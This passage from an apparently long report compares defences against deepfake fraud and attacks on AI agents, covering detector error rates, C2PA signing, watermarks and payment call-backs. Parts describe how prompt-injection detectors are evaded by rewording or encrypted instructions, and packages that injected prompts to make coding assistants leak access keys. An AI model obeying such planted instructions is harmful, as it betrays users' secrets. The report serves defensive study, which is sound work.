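It is harder to say whether detectors work less well for some groups of people. Chandra and colleagues found no significant difference by skin colour in images, but their image detectors performed so poorly overall that a difference might not have shown. BitMind's detector had an AUROC of 0.989 for one type of face swap on celebrity photographs, and 0.771 for the same type on FairFace, a collection designed to be racially balanced. FairFace's images are low in resolution, and Miyachi and Uys think the weak result probably arose because they scored the whole picture without first cropping it to the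 face. Ruling out a difference between groups would require photographs of equal quality from every group, all processed in the same way. A bank ought to have that evidence before it rejects customers because of a detector's result.

### Cloned voices and live calls

Benchmark results for detecting cloned voices have improved quickly this year. Podonos runs a leaderboard with 4,524 short English clips, half of them real and half from about 25 speech generators, and keeps the labels secret. The best error rate was 1.95% in May. *Neural Defend Ranks #1 in Global Audio Deepfake Detection Benchmark* (Selvarajan, Verma and Singh, 2026) reports that it had fallen to 0.07%, or three mistakes, by 29 October. All three authors work for Neural Defend, the company in first place.

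Voice deepfake detectors vary widely in accuracy. Pindrop, which specialises in voice security, flagged 6.2% of real clips and missed 3.7% of fakes. Hive missed 30.5% of fakes, and Reality Defender flagged 53.7% of the real speech it accepted for analysis. Podonos ran Hive and Reality Defender itself under an earlier procedure, so they may have improved since. Nine of the 11 detectors that anyone can download had accuracies between 48% and 63% on a test where guessing gives 50%.

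The top-scoring detectors may do worse on real calls. The genuine speech comes from three well-known public collections, which developers could have used for training. New entrants run their own detectors and submit the answers, and since October vendors have been able to see their results before deciding whether to publish them. Most importantly, nobody has published telephone results, although Podonos has released versions of the clips that imitate phone lines, including one that removes all sound below 300 and above 3,400 hertz.

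Live calls also leave little time for detection. Reality Defender took an average of 5.7 seconds per clip, longer than the average clip, and rejected every clip shorter than 1.5 seconds.

The best recent evidence on live video is Firc and colleagues' small experiment with random movements. Their complete system let through only 2 of 72 attacks. It also rejected 11.1% of genuine sessions, and that rate may be higher in a real service, because the researchers excluded sessions in which someone ran out of time and did not record how many there were.

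### How well people do unaided

People are a weak backup for detection tools. *Human performance in detecting deepfakes* (Diel, Lalgi and colleagues, 2024) combined 56 papers covering 86,155 participants and found an overall accuracy of 55.5%, which was not reliably better than guessing. Average accuracy was 62% for audio, 57% for video and 53% for images. A newer meta-analysis of still faces, *Are humans able to discriminate between real and deepfake faces?* (Stockner, Convertino and colleagues, 2026), covers 36 studies and 13,197 people. Accuracy was 56.1%, which was reliably above chance, and 62.2% in experiments that tried to improve it.

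Participants in these experiments knew that some of the material might be fake. A clerk on a routine call is not looking for a deepfake and would probably do worse.

People have one advantage over automated detectors, which is that unfamiliar conditions affect their judgement less. In an older experiment on speech, *Warning: Humans cannot reliably detect speech deepfakes*, listeners had an AUROC of 0.74. Automated detectors scored a perfect 1.00 under the conditions they were trained for and 0.25 under new ones. *Is this real?* also found that people judged videos better than two older algorithms did. Neither result is strong evidence about the best detectors of 2026, but a company using an old free detector may be better off trusting its staff.

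### Whether detection must lose

Many people suspect that detectors are bound to lose in the end. The argument goes like this:

1. As generators improve, fakes become more and more like authentic media.
2. A detector works only if some measurable difference remains.
3. Attackers can test fakes against detectors and use the ones that pass.
4. Detection will therefore end up no better than guessing.

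The second premise is a matter of mathematics. Take every possible test, and for each one subtract the chance that it flags an authentic recording from the chance that it flags a fake. Call the largest result *D*. For any detector,

true-positive rate ≤ false-positive rate + *D*

If *D*, the total variation distance between the distributions of real and fake recordings, is 0.1 and a bank tolerates 1% false alarms, no detector can catch more than 11% of the fakes. Putting both kinds of recording through the same phone line can't increase *D* and will usually reduce it. A detector that works on studio recordings can therefore be useless over the phone.

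In *From GAN-Based Models to GPT-5*, Guo, Jia and colleagues (2026) asked 524 people to judge faces from five generators released between 2020 and 2025, and found that faces from the newer ones were not necessarily harder to spot. Overly smooth skin appeared in more than half of the sample images from Stable Diffusion 3.5, released in 2024, but in none from StyleGAN2, released in 2020. Training helped the participants, and the 342 who returned five months later had not become significantly worse. Generators evidently improve unevenly, but the study used unedited images with visible faults, which developers can try to fix. Length helps defenders more dependably, because a minute of speech usually contains more evidence than a second.

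Defenders can weaken the third premise by keeping a detector private, so that a caller never learns the score. Commercial detectors are hard to keep private because an attacker can often become a customer. The RAID results show that an attacker can also practise on other detectors and still do well against one they have never tried. Frequent updates make that practice go out of date sooner, and BitMind's figures suggest that updating makes a difference of several points of AUROC within half a year.

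Most criminals don't need to beat the best detector. A fraudster with a free face-swap program and a stolen photograph will try many victims and move on when one has a good defence, so detectors that recognise the output of popular tools can stop a lot of this fraud. But cheap tools improve too, and a single skilled person can build an evasion method into a program that many others download.

The argument rules out any permanent guarantee that detection will work. It also suggests that detection will fail first where an organisation can tolerate very few false alarms, long before fakes and authentic recordings become identical. It doesn't prove that detection is about to stop working, and the leading voice detectors have improved a great deal since May.

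### A call centre's alarms

Suppose a bank's call centre receives 100,000 calls a month, and one in 10,000, or 10 calls, uses a cloned voice. The table uses the error rates from the October leaderboard, the same arithmetic as for injection detectors, and five minutes of staff time to check each alarm.

| Detector | Cloned voices caught, of 10 | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real | Staff hours a month |
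|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Defend | 10 | 100 | 9% | 9 |
| deetech.ai | 10 | 400 | 2.4% | 34 |
| Hive | 7 | 2,400 | 0.3% | 201 |
| Pindrop | 10 | 6,200 | 0.2% | 517 |

Even with the best detector, ten of every eleven alarms would be for genuine customers. The bank could accept this if an alarm led only to an extra check, such as calling the customer back on a known number, but not if it froze the account. At Pindrop's rates, finding ten fraudsters would require about three full-time employees to carry out the checks.

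Even the top row is optimistic, because Neural Defend's false-positive rate is based on only two or three mistakes in 2,262 real clips. The true rate could be around 0.3%, which would mean 300 false alarms. If a telephone line raised the rate to 1%, there would be 1,000 false alarms, and only about one alarm in a hundred would be real.

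## Checking origin and identity instead of appearance

Checks on origin and identity establish where a file came from or who made a request, and they work the same way however realistic a fake is. For example, when a bank calls a customer back on a known number, it doesn't matter how real the first caller's voice sounded.

### What C2PA signs

The main standard for recording a file's origin comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), a group of camera makers, technology companies and news organisations. The standard uses hashes and digital signatures, as signed model files do. For example, a driver might use a phone that supports the standard to photograph a dented car for an insurer.

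1. The phone records facts about the photo, such as the time, the device and whether AI was involved. C2PA calls these assertions. One of them contains a hash of the image.
2. The phone's software lists the assertions in a claim and signs the claim with a private key. The assertions, claim and signature form a manifest, which travels with the file.
3. The driver crops the photo in an editing program that also supports C2PA. The program adds a manifest that records the crop, and signs it with its own key.
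4. The insurer's software recomputes the hash, checks the signatures and looks up the signers on a list of trusted ones. A time stamp from a trusted service shows whether a signer's certificate was valid at the time.

According to C2PA's *Content Credentials*, trust decisions rest on the identity of the signer. The signer is usually the company behind the phone or program, not the driver. If the checks succeed, the insurer knows who signed the photo and that nobody has changed the protected parts since. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026) points out that some parts of a file can fall in an "exclusion range", which the check ignores.

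### How signed media can mislead

The signature does not show that the accident happened, because the driver could have photographed somebody else's car or a picture on a screen. Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026) warn in *Media Integrity and Authentication* that valid provenance does not prove that content is true. They work for Microsoft, which co-founded C2PA, so they have little reason to exaggerate its weaknesses.

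Camera-feed substitution is a worse problem because, according to *Signing Right Away* (2025), ordinary C2PA software will sign the substituted video. Young and colleagues conclude that a conventional offline camera cannot provide high-confidence provenance and that manufacturers need to protect the signing process inside the device's hardware. Since version 2.3 of the standard, a certificate can show how secure the signing device is, but this helps only if the viewer's software displays that information.

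An attacker can also make a real photo look fake. For example, they could use an AI tool to retouch a patch of sky in a genuine news photo. The tool accurately records that AI altered the image, and a website that displays only "made with AI" then discredits the whole picture. Young and colleagues call this a reversal attack and suggest showing viewers which parts of the image were edited.

### When a platform strips the data

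Social media sites usually process uploaded files, which often removes the manifest. The Washington Post posted a signed video from OpenAI's Sora generator on eight platforms. None kept the C2PA data, and only YouTube displayed any sign of the video's origin, according to a copy of the newspaper's article in the AI Incident Database.

Indicator, a publication about online deception, ran a larger test of whether platforms label AI content. Its reporter made more than 200 images and videos with tools from Google, Meta and OpenAI and posted them on five platforms. LinkedIn and Pinterest labelled 67%, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labelled 15 of 105 images. IPTC, which sets metadata standards for the press, dates the audit to March 2026. It says some of the failures occurred because Meta's generator records AI use in a different format, which LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube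 apparently did not examine.

Once the manifest is gone, the file is indistinguishable from one that never had a manifest. The insurer could treat a missing manifest as suspicious only if nearly all honest customers sent signed photos and nothing removed the signatures in transit. *From Forensics to Ecosystems* (2026) makes the same point about platforms.

C2PA therefore allows a backup, called a soft binding, that lets a viewer find a copy of the lost manifest in a database. One kind is a watermark, an invisible mark in the content. Another is a fingerprint, a short code that software computes from the content and compares with a registry. Fingerprints don't require changing the image, but they can match the wrong image. At one false match per ten million comparisons, a search of a million images would produce a false match about one time in ten.

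### How a watermark leaves a pattern

Google's SynthID marks images after a generator has made them. One neural network makes tiny changes to the pixels, and another learns to recognise those changes even after someone has edited the image. The mark can carry a short code, such as one identifying the generator. By May, Google had marked more than 100 billion images and videos, according to Tech Newsday's *Google scales AI detection efforts with AI watermarking tech SynthID* (2026).

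Text has no pixels to adjust, so a generator hides the pattern in its choice of words. Dao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Are AI Watermarks Valid?*, describe several methods, of which KGW is the easiest to follow. Before choosing each word, the generator uses a secret key and the previous word to select a "green list", here half the vocabulary. It then makes green words slightly more likely. A reader notices nothing, but someone with the key can count the green words. If an unmarked 100-word passage has an even chance of a green word each time, the probability of 70 or more is

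Σ C(100, *i*) / 2¹⁰⁰ for *i* = 70 to 100 ≈ 0.00004

or about 1 in 25,000. SynthID's text version uses a more elaborate rule that favours words to which the key gives higher values. Google uses it in Gemini, and Anthropic has adapted it for Claude.

### Survival and false alarms

*SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025) tested image watermarks using 10,000 photographs and 30 common changes, including compression, cropping and colour adjustment. The researchers set each detector to flag an average of 0.1% of unmarked images across the harshest versions of these changes.

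| Watermark | Detected, random strength | Detected, harshest strength |
|---|---|---|
| SynthID-O | 99.98% | 99.72% |
| WAM | 90.6% | 83.4% |
| VideoSeal 1.0 | 89% | 77% |
| TrustMark-Q | 79% | 69% |
| InvisMark | 70% | 60% |

The researchers work for Google DeepMind, and SynthID-O is the version Google offers to partners, not the one in its own products. *Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance* (Kazempourradi, Mojtahedi and Mohseni, 2026), an independent comparison of openly available watermarks, found PixelSeal the best all-round choice for images and video, and AudioSeal for sound. It also found a serious fault in TrustMark, whose standard detectors reported a mark in 5.9% to 15.3% of unmarked images. A viewer can avoid most of these errors by checking for the specific code expected.

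These tests mainly cover routine processing. Editing with an AI image generator weakens a watermark more because the generator rebuilds the picture. Young and colleagues cite methods that remove watermarks almost perfectly with little visible damage to the image.

Text watermarks have a different weakness, which is that their false-positive rate depends on the key. The 1-in-25,000 figure is an average over all possible keys, but a company normally picks one key and keeps it. Suppose 90% of keys never flag human writing and the other 10% flag a tenth of it. The average false-positive rate is 1%, but a company with an unlucky key gets 10%. Dao and colleagues tried 1,000 keys per method and found false-positive rates above 40% in the worst cases, for detectors advertised at 1%.

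SynthID's text detector avoids the key problem by setting its threshold on a sample of unmarked text, but then it works properly only on similar text. On Python code, every key exceeded the advertised rate. (Google has not published its exact detector, so the researchers tested the version they think it uses.)

For methods like KGW, Dao and colleagues propose requiring stronger evidence. To keep the overall false-positive rate below 1%, a company could allow a 0.5% chance of choosing a bad key and a 0.5% false-positive rate with a good one. The detector would then raise an alarm only when the calculated probability is at most 0.005 × 0.005, or 1 in 40,000. In the 100-word example, this raises the threshold from 63 green words to 71. The correction does not work for SynthID's text detector, whose probabilities depend on the sample used to calibrate it.

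### Why a missing watermark proves nothing

The generator may never have added a mark, or someone may have removed it. Suppose a share *w* of the fakes a company receives come from generators that add a mark, and its detector finds a share *d* of those marks. If genuine recordings have no mark, then finding none multiplies the odds that a recording is fake by

1 − *wd*

If only 10% of the fakes had a mark and the detector found nearly all of them, this would be about 0.9, so a clean result would hardly change the company's view. Criminals can choose their tools, so *w* is probably low in fraud cases.

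The tool that reports the result can also be wrong. The fact-checking site Lead Stories (2026) showed that Gemini failed to report a SynthID mark in a video after checking an unmarked image in the same chat. The Intercept (2026) received contradictory answers about a doctored photo that the White House had posted, including that it was authentic. An investigator should start a new chat for each file or use a dedicated detector.

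### What Article 50 requires

Article 50(2) of the EU AI Act requires providers of AI systems that generate audio, images, video or text to mark the output in a machine-readable form, so that others can detect it as artificial. The method must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as technically feasible. The Act does not prescribe a technique or a minimum detection rate. Under Article 50(4), organisations that use such systems must disclose deepfakes to the public. ComplianceHub.Wiki notes that they must also disclose AI-written text on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and someone holds editorial responsibility.

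Article 50 has applied since 2 August 2026. Kazempourradi and colleagues report that an amending law gave systems already on the market until 2 December to comply with the marking rule. That deadline has passed, so the rule now covers both old and new systems. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher. The European Commission has issued guidelines, and the law firm Cobalt says that a code of practice on marking is voluntary. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic starts marking all of Claude's output worldwide* that Anthropic signed the code and now marks Claude's output worldwide.

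The law should make more of the output from mainstream tools identifiable, but it will do little against a fraudster who runs a free face-swap program at home and doesn't intend to comply.

### Four checks on a payment request

A company can also protect its money without examining the recording at all.

In a call-back check, the employee hangs up and calls the supposed manager on a number the company already had. ThePrint lists this among recommended practices, along with agreed "safe words". The check fails if the attacker has changed the company directory or taken over the manager's phone, or if the employee uses a number from the suspicious message.

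A second incoming call is no substitute for checking the caller's identity. US prosecutors have charged three people over about $129 million taken from companies through AI imitations of executives and lawyers. None has been convicted on these charges, and lawyers for one deny them. Heaton (2026), in *A fake CEO, then a fake lawyer*, explains that the second voice was meant to stop the victim from checking the first. An employee might reasonably think two people had confirmed the deal, although the fraudsters had arranged both calls.

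Two-person approval assumes that the second person checks independently. If each person would be deceived 30% of the time, independent checks would both fail 9% of the time. If the second person trusts the first instead of checking, the figure stays near 30%. Senior staff can be deceived too. IBTimes UK's *Scammers Posed as Chairman of Singapore-Based Firm and Tricked CEO* (2026) describes a chief executive who sent $36.3 million to fraudsters posing as his chairman on WhatsApp.

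With hardware-backed login, a security key or a chip in a phone signs a fresh random number from the company's system, using a private key that never leaves the device. An attacker who has only cloned an executive's voice cannot produce that signature. The company still has to assume that nobody has stolen the device, hijacked a session after login, or persuaded the help desk to register a new key. The login protects payments only if staff refuse orders that arrive any other way, and a genuine executive can still be tricked into approving a fraud.

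A payment delay holds transfers to a new recipient, perhaps for 24 hours, and helps only if somebody discovers the fraud in that time. In a case described by the Singapore Police Force (2025), a company employee sent over $499,000 after a Zoom call with a deepfake chief executive. He realised it was a fraud the next day, when the fraudsters asked for another $1.4 million. By then most of the money had gone to Hong Kong, although police recovered it. A 24-hour hold might have kept it in the account.

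### The Arup fraud, step by step

The British engineering firm Arup lost HK$200 million (about US$25.6 million) through its Hong Kong office in January 2024. The sequence of events below comes from police and press accounts.

1. In mid-January, an employee in the finance department received a message apparently from the firm's UK-based chief financial officer about a secret transaction. Kong, in *‘Everyone looked real’*, reports that it looked like phishing. The employee had doubts but put them aside, according to Fortune (2024).
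2. He joined a group video call in which everyone else was fake. In a written reply to legislators, Hong Kong government's *LCQ9*, officials said that the fraudsters had made the call in advance from public video and audio, so no real conversation took place. The Standard adds that the employee only had to introduce himself briefly.
3. The fake finance chief gave instructions, ended the call on a pretext and sent further orders by instant message.
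4. The employee made 15 transfers to five local bank accounts, within a week according to The Standard.
5. About a week later he spoke to head office and discovered the fraud. Police received a report on 29 January, according to HKFP (2024).

The accounts differ on some details. For example, The Standard mentions one-to-one video calls with other staff. The government's reply, which came after months of investigation, describes only the recorded group call.

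| Step | What could have stopped it without a detector | What would have depended on a score |
|---|---|---|
| First message | Calling the finance chief on a known number | An email filter recognising the phishing message |
| Video call | Asking an unexpected question, or requiring company logins to join | A deepfake detector flagging the video or voices |
| Instant messages | Accepting orders only through a payment system that the finance chief approves with a hardware key | Nothing for a deepfake detector to examine in typed text |
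| 15 transfers | A second approver who calls head office, or a hold on new accounts until someone does | The bank's software flagging unusual payments |

A call to the real finance chief at any of these steps would probably have ended the fraud. A video detector would have had only one chance to catch it, and the best commercial detector tested on material from that year was only 78% accurate. Asking a question would have exposed this recording, but a criminal using a live face swap could answer.

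Some controls would have needed careful design. A 24-hour hold alone would not have stopped any payment, because the employee contacted head office only about a week after the last one. A second approver in Hong Kong might also have failed, since The Standard reports that the fake finance chief had contacted the employee's colleagues too. A limit on single payments could have missed transfers that averaged HK$13 million each, so the limit would have had to apply to the combined total of payments to new accounts.

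Stronger login for the employee would not have helped, because he was the genuine user. Arup's chief information officer, Rob Greig, said in the World Economic Forum's *‘This happens more frequently than people realize’* (2025) that nobody had compromised the firm's systems. Hardware-backed login would have helped only if the real finance chief had been required to use it to approve the payments.

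### Pressure and delay

Employees may skip procedures when a senior person wants something quickly. The Arup fraudsters posed as busy executives so that the employee would hesitate to interrupt, and they called the transaction confidential, which discouraged him from asking colleagues. A written policy is weak protection against this pressure. It is safer to have the payment system withhold the money until someone else records a completed call-back, so that the employee cannot make an exception. Senior managers also have to accept the call without complaint, since an employee who is scolded for checking is unlikely to check again.

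These controls slow legitimate work, but a company can reserve them for new recipients, changed bank details and large sums. If 60 of its 3,000 monthly payments need a ten-minute call, the checks take ten hours a month. The delay may be a bigger problem than the staff time, especially during a real acquisition with a deadline. For such deals, a company can agree on the approvers and their contact numbers before negotiations start, and name a deputy in case the finance chief can't be reached when the payment is due.

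## How these defences compare with traditional controls

A hold on payments to new accounts protects a company from a forged letter as well as from a cloned voice, and companies used such holds long before deepfakes. Most of the newer defences similarly resemble an older control whose failures security teams have had decades to study. The table pairs each one with its closest traditional equivalent. Rules that limit actions come last because they work the same way in traditional and model-aware defence.

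| Control | Same answer every time? | What anyone can verify | How an adaptive attacker gets round it | How a flaw is fixed | Delay and false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antivirus signatures and web firewalls | Yes | Which patterns they block | Disguises the attack | A new rule, often within hours | Little delay; false alarms depend on the rules |
| Injection detectors | Usually, but a language-model judge may vary | Error rates on past tests | Rewords or encrypts the text | Retraining | Up to several seconds; some stop most harmless tasks |
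| Code signing | Yes | Who signed the file, and that it is unchanged | Steals the key or tampers before signing | Revoking the certificate | Almost none |
| Model signing | Yes | The same | The same | Revoking it and replacing the model | Almost none |
| Spam filters | Until the next update | Error rates on past mail | Keeps changing the message | Constant updates | Some genuine mail goes to the junk folder |
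| Deepfake detectors | Usually | Error rates on past tests | Uses a new generator or alters the fake | Retraining | Seconds; most alarms are false if fakes are rare |
| Email sender authentication | Yes | Which domain sent the message | Uses a lookalike domain or a hijacked account | New keys or settings | Little delay; forwarded mail can fail |
| Signed media | Yes | Which device or program signed the file | Films a screen or strips the signature | Revoking the certificate | Little delay; most genuine files are unsigned |
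| Patching a program | Yes | That the known attack now fails | Strikes before customers install the patch | Another patch | Days or weeks; may break something |
| Retraining a model | Not always | Success rates for the attacks tried | Finds a new attack | More training | The model may ignore legitimate content |
| Rules that limit actions | Yes | That the rule covers every such action | Stays within the rules | Changing the rule | Approvals and unfinished tasks |

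A small injection classifier with fixed weights normally gives the same text the same score every time, so it is as consistent as an antivirus signature. But an engineer can read the signature and work out what it will miss, and nobody can do that with the classifier's millions of parameters.

### Antivirus and web firewalls

An antivirus signature is a pattern of bytes taken from a known malicious file. A web application firewall similarly checks requests to a website for suspicious patterns. ModSecurity, a widely used free firewall of this kind, gives a request points for each suspicious pattern and blocks the request if the total is too high.

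In *ModSec-AdvLearn*, Floris, Scano and colleagues (2023) tested the ModSecurity firewall much as Liu tested injection detectors, with the false-positive rate fixed at 1%. The firewall's default rules caught 92.8% of SQL injections in one collection and 63.9% in another. Detection fell to 59.5% and 34.3% when a program repeatedly rewrote each attack, using up to 2,000 queries to the firewall and its score as a guide.

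Web application firewalls, which companies have trusted for years, are not obviously better at recognising attacks than the best prompt injection detector, which caught 82.2% of attacks on AgentDojo. The firewalls' advantage is that developers can remove the underlying SQL injection flaw with a parameterised query, whereas no comparable fix is expected for prompt injection.

Adding rules can make a firewall worse. Scano, Floris and colleagues (2024), in *ModSec-Learn*, found that switching from ModSecurity's basic rule set to its full set lowered detection from 92.5% to 68.6% at the same false-positive rate, because the extra rules caused more false alarms. Using machine learning to weight the rules raised detection to about 99%. Training on rewritten attacks also recovered most of the detection lost to the adaptive attacker, although Floris and colleagues used the same rewriting program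 for training and testing.

In *WAFFLED*, Akhavani, Jabiyev and colleagues (2025) left the malicious part of each request undisguised and changed the formatting around it, so that the firewall and the website interpreted the request differently. They confirmed 1,207 bypasses in tests of five well-known firewalls, and list only Amazon's as not bypassed. The encrypted instructions exploited a similar gap, because Grok could decrypt them and scanners could not. Akhavani and colleagues closed the gap between firewall and website with a program that rewrites or rejects any request that breaks the official format. The same fix would not work for instructions in ordinary English, which has no official format to enforce.

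Antivirus software also struggles to recognise disguised attacks. Sophos' *AI Security 2026* (2026) describes an intruder who ran about a dozen AI agents inside a customer's network in May. The agents wrote malware and tested it against products from Sophos, CrowdStrike and Microsoft, trying more than 70 ways to avoid detection. Sophos' analysts thought the evidence did not fully support the near-universal success claimed in the agents' notes. But the agents did weeks of work in days, and the intruder later used the results to deploy ransomware.

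Injection detectors need constant retraining because attacks keep changing, according to *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (2025). Antivirus software needs new signatures for the same reason.

### Signatures and sender checks

Code signing and model signing use the same mathematics, and neither can detect tampering that happened before signing. In 2020, attackers added a backdoor to a network-management program from the American company SolarWinds before the company signed it, and thousands of customers installed an update with a valid signature. Once investigators knew about the backdoor, they could find the added code and the company could remove it. A company that discovers it has signed a poisoned model can revoke the signature, but it can't find and remove the bad behaviour in the weights with the same confidence.

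Email sender authentication is the traditional control most similar to signed media. The owner of an internet domain publishes which servers may send its mail and a key for checking signatures, and the recipient's mail system checks each message against them. Like C2PA, this identifies the sender but does not show that the message is true. A fraudster can register a domain that differs by one letter from a trusted one, and mail from a hijacked account passes every check.

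An email domain owner can tell recipients to reject any message that fails the checks, so a missing signature becomes evidence of forgery. No camera maker or news agency can do this for every photo attributed to it, because platforms remove the signatures from so many genuine photos. A company can set a similar rule internally. If the finance chief announces that she never approves payments by video, staff can treat any video approval as false.

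### Patching and retraining

A patch replaces the faulty part of a program. The developer can rerun the attack to confirm that it fails, and test whether everything else still works. Most problems come later, when customers have to install the patch. According to Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026), an account of the telecoms company's annual breach report, organisations had fully fixed only 26% of the flaws on a US government list of exploited vulnerabilities, down from 38% a year earlier. The median time to a complete fix rose from 32 days to 43.

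Attackers can be much faster. Sophos reports that they exploited one flaw within 24 hours of a public demonstration. In June, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA, 2026) told federal agencies to fix high-risk flaws quickly and defer lower-risk ones. Agencies have three days to fix the most dangerous flaws and must check for signs of intrusion, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Orders Agencies to Patch by Risk, Not Severity*.

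Rushing a security change can also cause outages. Cloudflare, which carries a large share of the world's web traffic, changed how its firewall processes requests while responding to a newly disclosed flaw. The change caused about 25 minutes of failures for customers who account for roughly 28% of the traffic Cloudflare handles (Cloudflare, 2025).

If the provider hosts the model, retraining avoids the installation problem because the provider can replace the model for everyone at once. But developers can't find the faulty lines in a model, so retraining changes its behaviour more broadly. *Security–Fidelity Tradeoffs* (2026) measured this for four defences against prompt injection. If a model's data contains an instruction, the model can obey it, ignore it, or process it as the user asked. For example, a model translating an email should translate a planted instruction along with the rest.

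All four defences made models obey injected instructions less often, by 24 to 50 percentage points on average, but also made them ignore more text they should have processed. A database patch would be considered a failure for a similar omission, such as skipping some customers' surnames. SecAlign turned 54.0% of former hijacks into correct processing and 36.6% into omissions, while for DefensiveTokens the figures were 26.8% and 60.3%. Counting only successful attacks on the Llama 3.1 8B model would have made the two look about equally good, at 1.2% and 3.0%.

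### The argument that structure beats detection

Buffer overflows and cross-site scripting, like SQL injection, turn data into instructions. In a buffer overflow, an attacker sends a program more data than its buffer can hold. The excess overwrites neighbouring memory and can change what the processor does next. In cross-site scripting, an attacker posts a comment containing code, and later visitors' browsers run it as part of the page.

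Narisetty and colleagues list the defences that contained buffer overflows and cross-site scripting. Programs began to check the length of their input, and processors stopped running anything stored in memory meant for data. Websites converted special characters so that browsers would display posted code as text, and specified which sources of code browsers should accept. These defences worked without having to recognise an attack. Telephone companies had a similar problem because control tones travelled on the same channel as callers' voices, so callers could forge them. The companies moved the controls to a separate channel.

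Narisetty and colleagues conclude that "detection lost and structure won". By this reasoning, a company should put its effort into limiting what an agent can do rather than into injection detectors, which try to recognise bad input. David C gives similar advice and is particularly wary of lists of forbidden phrases, because an attacker can endlessly reword a request.

A structural fix works only where developers use it, and SQL injection flaws still appear. Sophos reports that attackers exploited one this year in LiteLLM, a program that connects applications to language models, within 36 hours. Attackers can also adapt to a fix. When processors stopped running data as code, attackers chained together pieces of the program's own code instead. The equivalent against an agent would be an attack that uses only permitted tools, which Narisetty and colleagues name as the next thing to test.

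The analogy with parameterised queries is also imperfect. A parameterised query stops the database from treating data as instructions, but a limit on tool calls leaves the model just as likely to do so and only restricts the consequences. The stronger reason to prefer such limits is that Progent's rules stopped more attacks than the PIGuard detector when both faced the same adaptive attacker.

Some detectors are stronger than others. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026), an automated attacker tried to extract secrets from a model over hundreds of rounds. Every defence that relied on the model eventually failed. A detector written in ordinary code, which checked the model's replies, let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks, though protecting known secrets is far easier than recognising bad intentions.

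Detection can also give defenders more time to respond. In December 2025, developers disclosed React2Shell, a flaw that let outsiders run their own code on many web servers. Vercel's *Our $1 million hacker challenge for React2Shell* reports that the hosting company's firewall blocked more than 6 million attempts to exploit it. Vercel also paid researchers to get past the firewall, and they found 20 ways to do so. The company then added a second defence inside the running programs, which disabled the function the attack needed, however the request was written.

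That second defence recorded every attack it stopped, so Vercel could see what the firewall had missed. Vercel calls the firewall highly effective but gives no miss rate, and still tells customers to patch. A company could do the same for agents by recording each tool call that a rule blocks after the detector has allowed the text that prompted it. Each of these blocks means that either the detector missed an attack or the rule is too strict.

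### Spam and deepfakes

Spam filters are the obvious counterexample, since they only recognise bad input and have never been complete, yet hardly anyone would give them up. They succeed partly because a missed message does so little harm. Suppose a filter catches 99% of bad messages and 100 arrive. If they are advertisements, one gets through and somebody deletes it. If each is an independent attempt to make an agent leak a contract, and any that passes the filter works, the chance of at least one leak is:

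1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

Spam filters have other advantages over deepfake detectors. An email provider sees the same message arrive in thousands of mailboxes and learns from users who report it. A false alarm usually does little harm because the message is still in the junk folder. A detector on a payment call has only one conversation to analyse and no reports from other victims, and the call may end in an irreversible transfer.

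Some deepfake detection resembles spam filtering. A bank that receives thousands of selfie videos a week faces many low-effort attempts at fraud, can send doubtful videos to a reviewer, and can look for the same fake face in several applications. A detector that misses some fakes could still be well worth using there.

Structural defences face a different problem with deepfakes, because the target is a person. A clerk has to act on some of what she sees and hears, and no programmer can make her mind separate instructions from data. David C's phrase "inherently confusable deputy" describes her quite well. Where the harm requires an action that the company controls, the remedy is the same as for an agent. The company accepts that she may be deceived and has the payment system block any transfer that hasn't been confirmed by a call-back. But if a fake video of the chief executive announces heavy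 losses to the public, the harm is that people believe it. The company can only try to expose the fake and publish a genuine statement that people can verify.

### Whether attackers have changed their methods

A security budget should also reflect what attackers do now. Using its own investigations and data from a customer base of more than 625,000 organisations, Sophos concluded that AI is mainly speeding up familiar attacks. Its report describes the evidence for entirely new types of attack as "limited rather than absent". Sophos sells security products and services, so it has a commercial interest in both of the report's main messages, that existing kinds of detection still work and that customers must move faster.

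Verizon similarly concluded in its breach report that AI mostly automates and scales "techniques defenders already know how to detect" (quoted in CGTN, 2026). According to TechTarget, less than 2.5% of the AI-assisted actions in the report involved uncommon techniques. For the first time in the report's 19 years, exploited software flaws had overtaken stolen passwords as attackers' most common way in.

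Verizon's AI findings came from work with Anthropic, which published a longer analysis, *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026). It examined 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity. All 13,873 recorded actions fitted MITRE's ATT&CK catalogue, and 64.7% of the account holders had used AI to disguise files or code.

The perfect fit is less impressive than it sounds, because the researchers chose accounts with enough detail to map onto the catalogue. They also point out that the catalogue has no entry for an AI that runs a whole attack by itself, the feature that distinguished the most dangerous case. A record of what criminals ask Claude to do would rarely show whether someone had hijacked a company's agent or deceived its clerk.

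The evidence is also going out of date quickly. Verizon's incident data end in October 2025 and Anthropic's account data end in March 2026. Between the first and second halves of Anthropic's study, the share of account holders rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% to 56%. Verizon warned that its assessment might soon be obsolete. Sophos adds that AI often leaves no trace in an attack, so investigators probably undercount its use.

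Some recent attacks combine old and new methods. Sophos describes at least 19 malicious software packages with names resembling those of genuine developer tools, which is an old trick. Once installed, they used prompt injection to make developers' AI assistants collect access keys and send them out. Sophos also cites figures from the security firm Mandiant showing that 11% of intrusions began with voice phishing and 6% with email phishing, but does not say how many callers used a cloned voice.

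This is a good reason to keep prioritising patching and strong logins over AI-specific defences. It is much less useful for assessing a company's own AI agent if that agent can send contracts to strangers.

### Five controls for one firm

A hypothetical firm has an AI agent that reads incoming email, searches company documents and sends messages. Its finance director approves large payments by video call. The firm already has tested backups and two-step login, which would otherwise be its first priorities. All the figures below are invented and assume that staff time costs $50 an hour.

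The firm estimates three expected losses a year:

- **Fake payment call:** a 4% chance of losing $2 million, or $80,000
- **Intrusion through an unpatched system:** a 5% chance of losing $1 million, or $50,000
- **Hijacked agent:** a 10% chance of losing $400,000, or $40,000

It ranks controls by the loss they prevent minus their cost. The fourth and fifth address only what earlier controls leave over.

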